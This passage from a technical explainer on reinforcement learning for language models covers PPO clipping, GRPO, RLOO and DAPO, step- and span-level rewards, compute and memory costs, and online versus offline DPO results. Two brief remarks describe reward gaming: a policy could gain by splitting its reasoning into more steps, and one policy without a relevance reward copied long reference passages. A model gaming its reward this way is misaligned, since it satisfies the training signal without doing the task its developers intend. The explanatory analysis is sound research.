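| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises its probability |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers its probability |

There is no further gain from raising a good token's probability once it has become 20% more probable, or from lowering a bad token's probability once it has become 20% less probable. Taking the minimum preserves the gradient when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. Clipping doesn't strictly limit the probability ratio, because updates for other tokens can still push it outside the range.

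On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, the objective averaged 0.82 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Tighter clipping gave 0.76 and looser clipping gave 0.70. With no clipping, the average was −0.39, which was negative because of a very low score on one task.

Clipping and the KL penalty both limit how far the policy moves, but from different starting points. Clipping discourages large moves away from the policy that generated the current batch, so the starting point resets with each new batch. The KL penalty discourages total drift from the reference model, since many small moves could add up to a large one.

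### Replacing the critic with other responses

The critic is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it a considerable burden on memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* adds that it may be hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. GRPO drops it. The policy generates a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and each response's advantage is its score relative to the group:

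$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in response $i$ gets this same advantage. Suppose the policy answers a math question five times and is right three times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so tokens in the correct answers get an advantage of +0.82 and tokens in the wrong ones get −1.22.

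These advantages go into PPO's clipped objective. GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss, which keeps it from complicating the advantages, and estimates it for each token as

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

with both probabilities taken at that token. This expression is never negative. For the token with probabilities of 0.6 under the policy and 0.3 under the reference model, it is 0.19, and with the two reversed it is 0.31, so a single token can no longer earn a bonus.

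*DeepSeekMath* argues that a group-relative advantage suits reward models because they learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. As in the Bradley-Terry model, adding a constant to every score makes no difference. Doubling every score does not change the advantage either, because the standard deviation also doubles. In a group of two, the higher-scoring response gets +1 and the other gets −1, whether their scores differ by five points or a hundredth of a point. GRPO then uses the reward model only to rank the responses, and its first update resembles DPO's, which Cai wrote as REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1. Larger groups preserve the relative spacing of the scores but still discard their overall scale.

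Lambert notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt. With right-or-wrong rewards, a small group often gives no training signal, because identical rewards give every response an advantage of zero. If the policy answers a question correctly 95% of the time, all the responses in a group of eight will be correct about 66% of the time, compared with about 4% for a group of 64.

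DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. It also averages over all the tokens in a group, which gives them equal weight. GRPO averages within each response first, so a token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the weight of a token in an equally wrong answer of 100. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO for mathematics and omits the KL penalty to encourage exploration.

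*DeepSeekMath* made only one update from each batch of samples, so every ratio equaled 1 and clipping had no effect. Apart from the KL term, the update was an ordinary policy gradient step. The paper also describes an iterative version for when the reward model falls behind the policy. It continues training the reward model on the policy's recent outputs, mixed with 10% of older data, and then makes the current policy the new reference model, so the KL penalty limits movement only from that latest reference. GRPO began with mathematics, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reinforcement learning stage that also used prompts from writing, role-playing and question answering.

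RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) also generates a group, but it compares each response with the average of the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

In the example with three correct answers out of five, a correct answer gets $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and a wrong one gets $0 - 0.75 = -0.75$. Leaving a response out of its own baseline makes the estimate unbiased. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of a score difference still matters. It also uses the plain REINFORCE update without clipping. Zeng and colleagues report the argument that gradient estimates vary too little in language model fine-tuning to justify PPO's clipping.

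ReMax needs only one additional response as a baseline, the greedy response, which the policy generates by always choosing the most probable token. It subtracts the greedy response's reward from the sampled response's reward. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, a sample gets +1 when only it is right, −1 when only the greedy response is right, and 0 when both are right or both are wrong. The policy therefore learns only from samples whose result differs from that of the greedy response.

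### Blame for one wrong step

The baseline affects which parts of a response get the blame for a mistake. Take this problem: a baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls, sells 30 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 6. How many bags does he fill? The policy answers in four steps:

1. The number of rolls is 4 × 12.
2. 4 × 12 = 42.
3. 42 − 30 = 12 rolls remain.
4. 12 ÷ 6 = 2 bags.

The correct answer is 3, so the response earns 0. Only step 2 contains an error, since steps 3 and 4 are sound arithmetic on a wrong number. Suppose that the critic's estimates before the four steps are 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Treating each step as one action, with no discounting and no KL penalty, the advantages are:

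| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's estimate before the step | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| PPO, $\lambda = 0$ | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| PPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | −0.19 | −0.58 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| PPO, $\lambda = 1$ | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| GRPO with a group average of 0.6, before normalisation | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

At $\lambda = 0$, step 2 gets most of the negative advantage, and the correct setup in step 1 gets a small positive one. Steps 3 and 4 get small negative advantages because each was a chance to notice the error. The four advantages add up to −0.6, the amount by which the reward fell short of the critic's initial estimate. GRPO computes the same shortfall by comparing the response's reward with those of its group, but applies it in full to every token.

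GRPO can still learn that step 1 is harmless. If all five responses in the group start with it, the step gets +0.4 three times and −0.6 twice before normalisation, and these cancel out if the responses are equally long. The wrong multiplication appears only in failed answers, so nothing offsets its penalty. GRPO needs many samples to distinguish the two steps, whereas an accurate critic can do it within one response.

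A critic may not be that accurate. If it predicted 0.6 before every step, the one-step advantages would be 0, 0, 0 and −0.6, so the entire penalty would fall on the last step, a correct division. At $\lambda = 1$, every step would get an advantage of −0.6, as in GRPO.

"Fine-grained" can describe either the advantages or the feedback. In this example, PPO's advantages differ from step to step, but the only feedback was a single 0 for the whole answer. The critic had to estimate the differences between steps based on its training on other answers. Feedback on the parts of a response would provide that information directly.

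### Feedback on spans of text

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to mark the errors in long answers to factual questions. The workers could see reference passages and looked for three kinds of error: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; false or unverifiable claims; and missing information. They attached the first two kinds to specific words and the third to the whole answer.

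Workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false claim. The researchers therefore used coarser labels, judging relevance for each part of a sentence between commas or semicolons, factual accuracy for each sentence, and completeness once for the whole answer.

They trained a separate reward model for each kind of error, using labels on about 2,800 answers. The relevance model gives +1 to a segment without an error and −1 to a segment with one, and the factuality model detects errors in a similar way. The completeness model gives a score and learns from pairs of answers, like an ordinary reward model. In PPO, each reward goes to the last token of the segment it covers:

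$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j \mathbb{1}[t = T_j^k]\; w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward model for error type $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $T_j^k$ is the position where segment $j$ ends. The rest of PPO stays the same.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, someone asks whether water boils more quickly at high altitude. The policy's first sentence wrongly says that it takes longer, and its second correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for accuracy, a total of −0.2. The second gets +0.3 and +0.5, plus 0.3 for the completeness of the answer, a total of +1.1. An ordinary reward model gives the whole answer a single score of −0.35, which doesn't show where the mistake is. Span-level rewards still don't fully separate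 the two sentences, because at $\lambda = 1$ the advantage of a token in the first sentence includes the later +1.1. The critic has to subtract the reward that the policy could already have expected from the second sentence.

The weights on the reward models affect what kind of answers the policy learns to write. When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, answers became about 46% longer, and the reward models scored them as more accurate and complete but less relevant. With no relevance model at all, the policy copied long stretches from the reference passages. The reward models also make mistakes. On new answers, the relevance model classified 69.6% of segments correctly, and the factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly.

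For a second task, reducing toxic language, the researchers needed no new annotation because they used Perspective, an existing toxicity detector trained on millions of human judgements. After each sentence, they ran it on the text so far and set the reward to the previous toxicity score minus the new one. These rewards add up to a total that depends only on the toxicity of the finished text. The policy therefore has the same goal as it would with one score at the end, but it learns sooner which sentence caused the problem.

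This kind of rearrangement is called reward shaping, and the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues shows that it leaves true advantages unchanged. The sentence-by-sentence scores would be redundant with a perfect critic, but they can help an imperfect one by showing which sentence raised the toxicity.

### Feedback on reasoning steps

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished response. The labels for training a PRM can come from people who check each step. Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, produces them automatically for problems with known answers. A language model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on whether those attempts reach the right answer. *DeepSeekMath* built the training data for its reward model in the same way.

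Such a label and a critic measure nearly the same thing, the chance that a partial answer will lead to success. In the baker's problem, most attempts that continue from "4 × 12 = 42" would fail. The critic learns that chance from rollouts produced during training, while Math-Shepherd measures it beforehand from extra completions generated by whichever model is used to finish the solutions.

With the steps scored, developers still have to turn the scores into advantages. In the step-level version of GRPO, the PRM scores every step of every response in the group. The algorithm normalises all these scores together, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The advantage of a token is then the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and every later one:

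$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \sum_{j:\; \mathrm{end}(j) \ge t} \tilde{r}_{i,j}$$

where $\tilde{r}_{i,j}$ is the normalised score of step $j$ in response $i$ and $\mathrm{end}(j)$ is the position of that step's last token. Suppose that the four steps of the baker's problem get normalised scores of +0.5, −1, −0.5 and −0.5. The advantages are −1.5, −2, −1 and −0.5. Step 2 gets the most blame, as it should. But the correct first step gets three times as much as the last one, because the sum includes everything that went wrong afterwards.

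The number of steps also affects the advantage. If every step of a solution scores +0.5, the first step has an advantage of 2 when the solution has four steps and 4 when it has eight, so a policy could gain by splitting its reasoning into more steps. PPO avoids part of this problem when its critic is accurate, because the critic's estimate already includes the rewards expected from later steps. Whether step-level feedback produces better models than a single final score has to be tested separately by experiment.

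### Feedback on whole conversations

Conversations present the opposite difficulty, because a reply can look good on its own without helping the conversation reach its goal. A support assistant that asks for an error code may seem less helpful than one that guesses at a solution, but it may fix the problem sooner. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) therefore collects one preference between two complete conversations. Judging each turn separately would require comparing two possible replies at every turn, before the judge knew whether the conversation would reach its goal.

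The preference comes after the last turn, so the policy has to learn which earlier replies contributed to it. This requires the policy to plan ahead, whereas one trained on each turn separately only has to produce a next reply that seems good.

One way to divide a judgement of a whole trajectory among its steps is to assume that the trajectory's value is the sum of the values of its steps. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, train reward models for simulated robots and vehicles on this assumption. The model gives every step a reward, adds up the rewards in each of two segments of behaviour, and puts the totals into the Bradley-Terry formula. Training on the comparisons produces a reward for each step, although nobody judged the steps individually, and PPO can use those rewards as usual.

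Comparing two segments constrains only their total rewards, so the model can learn the rewards of individual steps only when those steps recur in different combinations. Metz and colleagues used 10,000 segments of 50 steps and computed the labels from each task's true reward instead of collecting them from people. They also converted other kinds of feedback into comparisons by treating a corrected trajectory as better than the original and a demonstration as better than random behaviour.

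Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, consider which trajectories to compare when a developer already has a fixed set of comparisons and can ask for only a few more. Their algorithm, PSPL, maintains a probability distribution over possible rewards, rather than a single reward model, and a second distribution over how the environment responds to actions. In a conversation, the environment would include the user, whose next message the developer can't predict exactly.

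The algorithm uses the existing comparisons to set its initial distributions over the reward and the environment. In each round, it draws two possible versions of the reward and the environment from these distributions and works out the best policy for each version. It then runs both policies once, asks the rater which trajectory is better, and uses the answer to update the distributions. After the last round, it returns the best policy for the most probable reward and environment. The two draws tend to produce different behaviour where the algorithm is still uncertain, which is where another comparison can be most informative.

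The rater model distinguishes two kinds of incompetence. A careless rater chooses partly at random, and more comparisons average out the mistakes. A misinformed rater has the wrong idea of what is valuable and may apply it consistently, so asking the same person again only repeats the error. Agnihotri and colleagues show that the algorithm does better when given the rater's level of competence. Their analysis assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a known way of summarising each trajectory as a list of features. They tested a more practical version on simulated control tasks and image generation, but not on language model conversations, which also motivated the work.

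## What does each method cost in computation, memory and labels?

PPO runs four models, GRPO three and DPO two. Besta and colleagues calculate how these differences affect resource use, using three measures from the theory of parallel computing. Work is the total number of arithmetic operations. Depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that must run in sequence, which sets a lower limit on elapsed time however many processors are available. Memory covers the models' parameters and everything else that training has to store.

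### Work and depth

A reference model, reward model or critic can read a finished response in one forward pass, which processes all the tokens at once. An update needs a forward pass and a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and takes about twice as many operations. Let $C$ be the operations per token in a forward pass, with a subscript for the model, and let $G$ be the operations needed to generate one response. For $N$ responses of $T$ tokens, to prompts of $S$ tokens, the expressions in the analysis simplify to

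$$W_{\mathrm{PPO}} = N\big[\,G + (S+T)\,(3C_{\pi} + C_{\mathrm{ref}} + C_{\mathrm{reward}} + 4C_{\mathrm{critic}})\,\big]$$

$$W_{\mathrm{GRPO}} = N\big[\,G + (S+T)\,(3C_{\pi} + C_{\mathrm{ref}} + C_{\mathrm{reward}})\,\big]$$

$$W_{\mathrm{DPO}} = N\,(S+T)\,(3C_{\pi} + C_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The critic counts four times in PPO, once for the pass that produces its estimates and three times for its update. A DPO pair counts as two responses.

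The formula for DPO has no $G$, which reduces depth more than work. A policy generates tokens one at a time, so a response of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 forward passes in sequence. Scoring the response adds one pass and the update adds two, so one iteration of PPO or GRPO has a depth of about 1,003 passes. DPO starts with the full text of both responses and can process all their tokens together, so its depth is about two passes, almost regardless of their length.

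Removing the critic reduces total computation and memory use. It hardly changes the depth (the number of steps that must run in sequence), because with enough processors the critic can run at the same time as the other models.

### A worked example

We assume that every model has $P$ = 8 billion parameters and every response has $T$ = 1,000 tokens, and we ignore the prompts. Each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass over the response takes $2PT$ operations, or 16 trillion. Generating the response also takes $2PT$ if the system stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. An update takes $6PT$.

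| | DPO | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate the response | – | 2PT | 2PT |
| Reference model's pass | 2PT | 2PT | 2PT |
| Reward model's pass | – | 2PT | 2PT |
| Critic's pass | – | – | 2PT |
| Update the policy | 6PT | 6PT | 6PT |
| Update the critic | – | – | 6PT |
| **Total per response** | **8PT** | **12PT** | **20PT** |
| Responses per prompt | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| **Total per prompt** | **16PT** | **96PT** | **20PT** |

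GRPO uses 40% less computation than PPO for each response but almost five times as much for each prompt, because it compares a group of responses. *DeepSeekMath* uses 64 responses per prompt, which would take 768PT. PPO with one response per prompt uses only a quarter more computation than DPO with a pair.

These totals assume that training uses each response for one update. PPO developers often train on the same batch several times, and four passes would raise the computation per response to 56PT for PPO and 30PT for GRPO.

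These estimates also assume a learned reward model and a KL penalty. In mathematics and code, a simple program can often replace the reward model by checking answers with negligible computation, and developers who omit the KL penalty don't need a reference model. Without either model, GRPO takes 8PT of computation per response, the same as DPO. The remaining difference is in the number of responses per prompt and the time it takes to generate them one token at a time.

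The estimate of $2PT$ also becomes too low for long responses, because each token attends to all the earlier ones. In a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, which is typical for 8 billion parameters, attention adds less than 2% to the computation in a forward pass over 1,000 tokens, but about 50% over 30,000 tokens.

### Memory

With a common configuration of the Adam optimiser, a trained parameter takes 16 bytes of memory: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages. A frozen parameter takes 2 bytes. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs 128 GB if it is trained and 16 GB if it is frozen.

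| | Trained models | Frozen models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 144 GB |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference, reward | 160 GB |
| PPO | Policy, critic | Reference, reward | 288 GB |

DPO's models would fit on two 80 GB GPUs, GRPO's would completely fill two, and PPO's would need four. Besta and colleagues point out that developers can compress frozen models or run them on separate machines, so the critic is a much heavier burden than the frozen reward model. DPO can do without its reference model during training because its dataset is fixed, so developers can compute the reference probabilities once and store them.

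The totals leave out the key-value cache and activations, which are the intermediate results that a backward pass needs. For the model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the cache takes about 0.5 GB per response of 1,000 tokens at 2 bytes per value, so generating 100 responses at once would need about 50 GB for the cache alone. Many recent models use smaller caches. Generating the responses in smaller batches also saves memory but takes longer.

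In practice, these omitted items can take more memory than the models. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup, 2026) reports a GRPO training run of Qwen2.5-7B on eight H200 GPUs. The run used an automatic checker and no KL penalty, so the policy was the only model it needed. At 16 bytes per parameter, the policy takes roughly 120 GB, but peak memory was 88.9 GiB on each GPU, or more than 700 GiB in total. Responses could reach 10,240 tokens, which makes both activations and caches large.

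### Why elapsed time differs from the operation count

Generating a response and scoring it take the same number of operations in the example, but generating it takes much longer. To produce each token, a GPU has to read all the model's parameters from memory, and at 2 bytes each they take up 16 GB. An H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second, so this takes about 5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes less than 0.02 milliseconds at the GPU's peak speed, and the arithmetic units are idle the rest of the time. Generating 1,000 tokens takes about 5 seconds at best. Scoring the finished response takes about 16 milliseconds, because the GPU can read each parameter once and use it for all 1,000 tokens.

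Generating many responses together uses the hardware more efficiently. Ignoring the caches, 100 responses take about 5 seconds, the same as one, because the GPU reads the parameters once per step for the whole batch. Scoring all 100 takes 1.6 seconds, so generation takes about three times as long as scoring, compared with 300 times for a single response. The caches limit how many responses developers can generate together.

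Uneven response lengths cause further idle time. If all but one response in a batch end after 500 tokens and the last continues to 4,000, the final seven eighths of the steps produce text for only that response. Besta and colleagues describe systems that score finished responses while the long ones continue. Enough overlap of this kind can keep generation from being the bottleneck, although each response must still be generated one token at a time.

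Training time can grow much more slowly than the number of operations. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO on 64 H100 GPUs took 61 hours for a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 90 hours for one with 9 billion, so a policy 11 times as large took about 1.5 times as long. These hours include reward judging, synchronisation and data movement, some of which depend little on policy size. But doubling the number of responses nearly doubled the time, from 61 to 119 hours for the 0.8-billion model.

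Extra responses add less computation when the policy trains on only some of them. *QLPO* (2026) generates 16 candidates per prompt, compared with eight for standard GRPO, but trains on only a selected subset. Across five models, its training time ranged from 8% less than GRPO's to 16% more. The policy's responses also became shorter during training, which offset part of the extra generation.

Extra scoring can add little training time because a single scoring pass is fast. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), a method that scored 24 candidates in one additional pass per iteration took between 5% less and 17% more training time than ordinary GRPO. The runs also differed in response length, which may explain why some were faster.

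### Measured training times

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) timed five methods that train on fresh responses. Each run used two GPUs to train a 7-billion-parameter policy to give helpful answers of up to 256 tokens. One of the methods, the paper's own DAR, fine-tunes the policy on its own responses and gives more weight to those with high advantages. Iterative fine-tuning is simpler. The policy generates four responses to each prompt and trains on the best one.

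| Method | Minutes per batch | Time saved compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 14.10 | – |
| GRPO | 12.85 | 9% |
| RLOO | 12.69 | 10% |
| DAR | 12.54 | 11% |
| Iterative fine-tuning | 11.79 | 16% |

Dropping the critic saved only about a tenth of the time, while the worked example suggests a saving of 40%. One reason is that the critic had only 1.5 billion parameters. By operation count, it accounts for about 15% of PPO's computation, and less once the much larger language model that scored the responses is included. The time saved may not be due to dropping the critic alone, because the researchers set PPO to four epochs per batch.

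Iterative fine-tuning was only 8% faster per batch than GRPO, even though it made one update per batch and the other methods generally made four. This suggests that generating and scoring the responses took most of the time for every method. Total run time also depends on the number of passes through the prompts. In the same paper, PPO, GRPO and RLOO made one or two passes, while online versions of DPO and two similar losses made five.

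GRPO can even be slower than PPO. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *Or Else*, trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on a single consumer GPU, where a PPO step took 4.4 seconds and a GRPO step took 8.9. Their critic was a single extra layer on the policy, so GRPO saved almost nothing by dropping it. GRPO also generated two responses per prompt instead of one, which was the most that would fit in the GPU's memory, and the system had to keep moving the reward model between the GPU and main memory.

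These timings come from one run per method and depend heavily on the implementation. When Rane and colleagues replaced PPO's clipped loss with another formula and changed nothing else, the step time fell from 4.4 to 1.3 seconds, a drop too large to come from the arithmetic of the loss.

The operation count is a better guide to training time for offline methods, where all the work can happen in parallel. SimPO, a ranking loss with no reference model, should need 6PT operations per response and DPO 8PT, so DPO should take a third longer. In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026), training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four A100 GPUs took 4 hours 20 minutes with DPO and 3 hours 11 minutes with SimPO, so DPO took 36% longer. The gap was wider in *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), which used Mistral-7B on two B200 GPUs. SimPO took about 1.5 hours per epoch, and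 two variants of DPO with a reference model each took about 2.33 hours, or 55% longer.

That DPO run on Llama-3-8B-Instruct used about 17 GPU-hours. Jin and colleagues estimate about 152 GPU-hours for GRPO with their 7-billion-parameter model, based on a shorter run of 100 steps. That is about nine times as many, and on faster GPUs. But the two runs had different tasks, data and response lengths, so the ratio doesn't measure the difference between the algorithms. The GRPO run generated about 460,000 responses, 16 per prompt, and a shorter run would have used proportionately fewer GPU-hours.

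### Costs outside the training loop

DPO training takes little computation partly because it starts after someone has generated and labelled the data. If developers generate both responses with an 8-billion-parameter model and score them with a reward model of the same size, this adds 8PT of computation per pair. The total is then 24PT, the same as for GRPO with two responses per prompt.

Developers can collect offline data once and use the same pairs for several epochs, or for several runs with different settings, whereas each GRPO run has to generate and score new responses. This matters because methods need tuning, which takes several runs. He and colleagues searched over six strengths of the KL penalty for GRPO and five for PPO, and they found PPO sensitive to its settings.

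Counting the time spent generating data can make an offline method slower than an online one. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, off-policy distillation, which trains a small model on a larger teacher's output, took 85 hours for the smallest model, compared with 61 for GRPO, and 104 hours for the largest, compared with 90. The distillation figures include the time the teacher spent generating text. Developers who use DPO also have to spend time generating data if they produce a preference dataset from scratch.

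When PPO and GRPO use a reward model, preparing it takes additional computation before policy training begins. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a pair takes two updates of 6PT, or 12PT in total, which is three quarters of what DPO uses on the same pair. In *Range-GRPO* (2026), preparing the reward model for one baseline took 2.6 of the 19 total hours. The reward model then occupied a fifth GPU while the policy trained on the other four.

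### The cost of labels

DPO and PPO can need the same amount of human labelling, because the same set of comparisons can train either a DPO policy or PPO's reward model. Labelling needs differ when training requires judgements of new responses. Comparing the 460,000 responses in the GRPO run in pairs would have taken people more than 3,800 hours at one minute per pair, and they would have had to finish each batch before training could continue.

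Developers avoid this delay by using a reward model or a general-purpose language model as the judge. He et al. tested how well general-purpose models agree with people's recorded choices, using 1,000 pairs from each of three datasets. Each judge scored every response from 1 to 10, and the response with the higher score counted as its choice. The cost column applies the worked example to a response of 1,000 tokens, with $P$ still at 8 billion, and counts only the pass that reads the response.

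| Judge | Cost per response | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 1.75PT | 67.3% | 72.1% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 18PT | 75.0% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 101PT | 79.3% | 74.3% | 81.6% |

The largest judge uses 58 times as much compute as the smallest. Its agreement is only 2 points higher on helpfulness but 20 points higher on harmlessness. Even the middle judge uses more compute per response than the rest of GRPO combined, which uses 10PT.

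How a judge is prompted can matter as much as its size. GPT-4's judgments matched people's on 79.1% of the harmlessness pairs when it scored each response separately, but on only 55.6%, not far above chance, when it had to choose between the two.

Labels for single steps usually take the most human work or computation to produce. A person who compares two ten-step solutions makes one judgement, but labelling every step requires up to 20. Math-Shepherd replaces these judgements with automatic labels, which require extra generation. Suppose a solution has ten steps of 100 tokens, and a model of the same size completes it eight times from the end of each of the first nine steps. These completions contain 36,000 tokens and require 72PT of computation. Generating the original solution required 2PT, and checking only its final answer would have required almost none.

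## Does training on fresh samples give better alignment, and how fresh must they be?

Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2023 that DPO matched or beat PPO on three tasks, even though DPO generates no text during training. If that held in general, the computation PPO uses to generate text would be wasted. Comparisons from 2024 suggested otherwise. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from universities, industry and open-source developers in which methods that sample during training consistently did better than purely offline ones.

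Researchers disagreed about the reason. Xu and colleagues compared offline DPO with PPO and argued that offline training is a harder optimisation problem. Tang and colleagues rejected several other explanations and concluded that feedback on the policy's own samples is valuable in itself. Tuning also affects such comparisons. Swamy and colleagues searched at length for good settings and got much higher scores from offline DPO than earlier papers had, including the paper that introduced DPO.

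Later experiments answer more of this question than a comparison of PPO with offline DPO can, because they keep the loss fixed and change only the source of the responses.

### Ranking losses on fresh samples

The DPO loss needs pairs of responses, but any model can write them, so developers can combine it with sampling. A copy of the policy, called the generator, writes several responses to each prompt, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them. The policy then trains with the DPO loss on a pair of one high-scoring and one low-scoring response. From time to time, the system copies the policy's new weights into the generator.

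*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses $s$ for the number of updates between copies of the policy's weights to the generator. Online DPO sets $s = 1$, so every update uses responses from the current policy. Offline training never copies the weights, so the generator remains the starting policy. Semi-online DPO covers the values in between. Iterative DPO, an earlier method, typically refreshes less often because the policy trains on the whole dataset before generating new responses.

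All three refreshed versions use the loss of a ranking-based method, but they sample and score the policy's own responses, as a trajectory-based method does.

Samples get older as $s$, the number of updates between refreshes, increases. With $s = 100$, the last update before a refresh trains on responses from a policy 99 updates old, and the average age is 49.5 updates. With $s = 10$, the average age is 4.5 updates.

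PPO and GRPO are less suited to old samples, because they estimate a gradient that depends on the current policy's behaviour. PPO's probability ratios correct for small differences between the old and new policies. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the proof behind this correction applies to the advantage of a single token, while GRPO gives one advantage to the whole response. They therefore ran GRPO only with fresh samples, so their experiments don't show how well it works with older ones.

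### Results at different sample ages

The experiments started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, the policy trained on competition problems with known answers, and a program marked each solution correct or incorrect. DPO paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one and skipped problems whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect. The offline run used solutions from the starting policy, marked by the same program, so it differed from the other runs in the age of its samples but not in how they were marked.

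The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over 50 attempts per problem, on three tests.

| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

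Offline DPO, which trains on the starting policy's solutions, gained 6.3 points on Math500, a little over half of online DPO's 11.3-point gain. Refreshing the generator every 100 updates was enough to get the rest. The four methods with refreshed samples scored within 1.7 points of each other on Math500, with standard errors of 1.1 to 1.3 points. Those errors reflect variation between attempts by the same trained model, and a second training run might differ by more.

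For open-ended requests, Lanchantin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses, and DPO trained the models on the best and worst response to each prompt. Two versions of GPT-4 then judged the trained models. The paper appears to have swapped the headings of two columns, so the table below uses the order that matches its other results for the same runs.

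| Method | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

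The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates. Online DPO beat offline DPO by 12 to 30 points, depending on the test and the judge. Online DPO and GRPO differed by at most 8 points, and GRPO scored higher on one of the four measures. In both tasks, the freshness of the samples mattered more than the choice between a ranking loss and a reinforcement learning algorithm.

Training could use older samples on some tasks than on others. A gap of 100 updates worked in mathematics but made training too unstable on WildChat, at least with the settings tested. The WildChat run had only 1,000 prompts, so 32 updates made a full pass through the data. Even $s = 10$ may have been too long, because that run scored 7 points lower than online DPO on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge. With GPT-4-1106 as the judge, the same two models scored almost the same.

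Lanchantin and colleagues also tried to improve the DPO loss. Training on every pair of a correct and an incorrect solution gave about the same results as training on one random pair, and so did adding the GRPO loss. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen response, one remedy for its falling probability, didn't help either. They explain that this probability didn't fall much in their runs.

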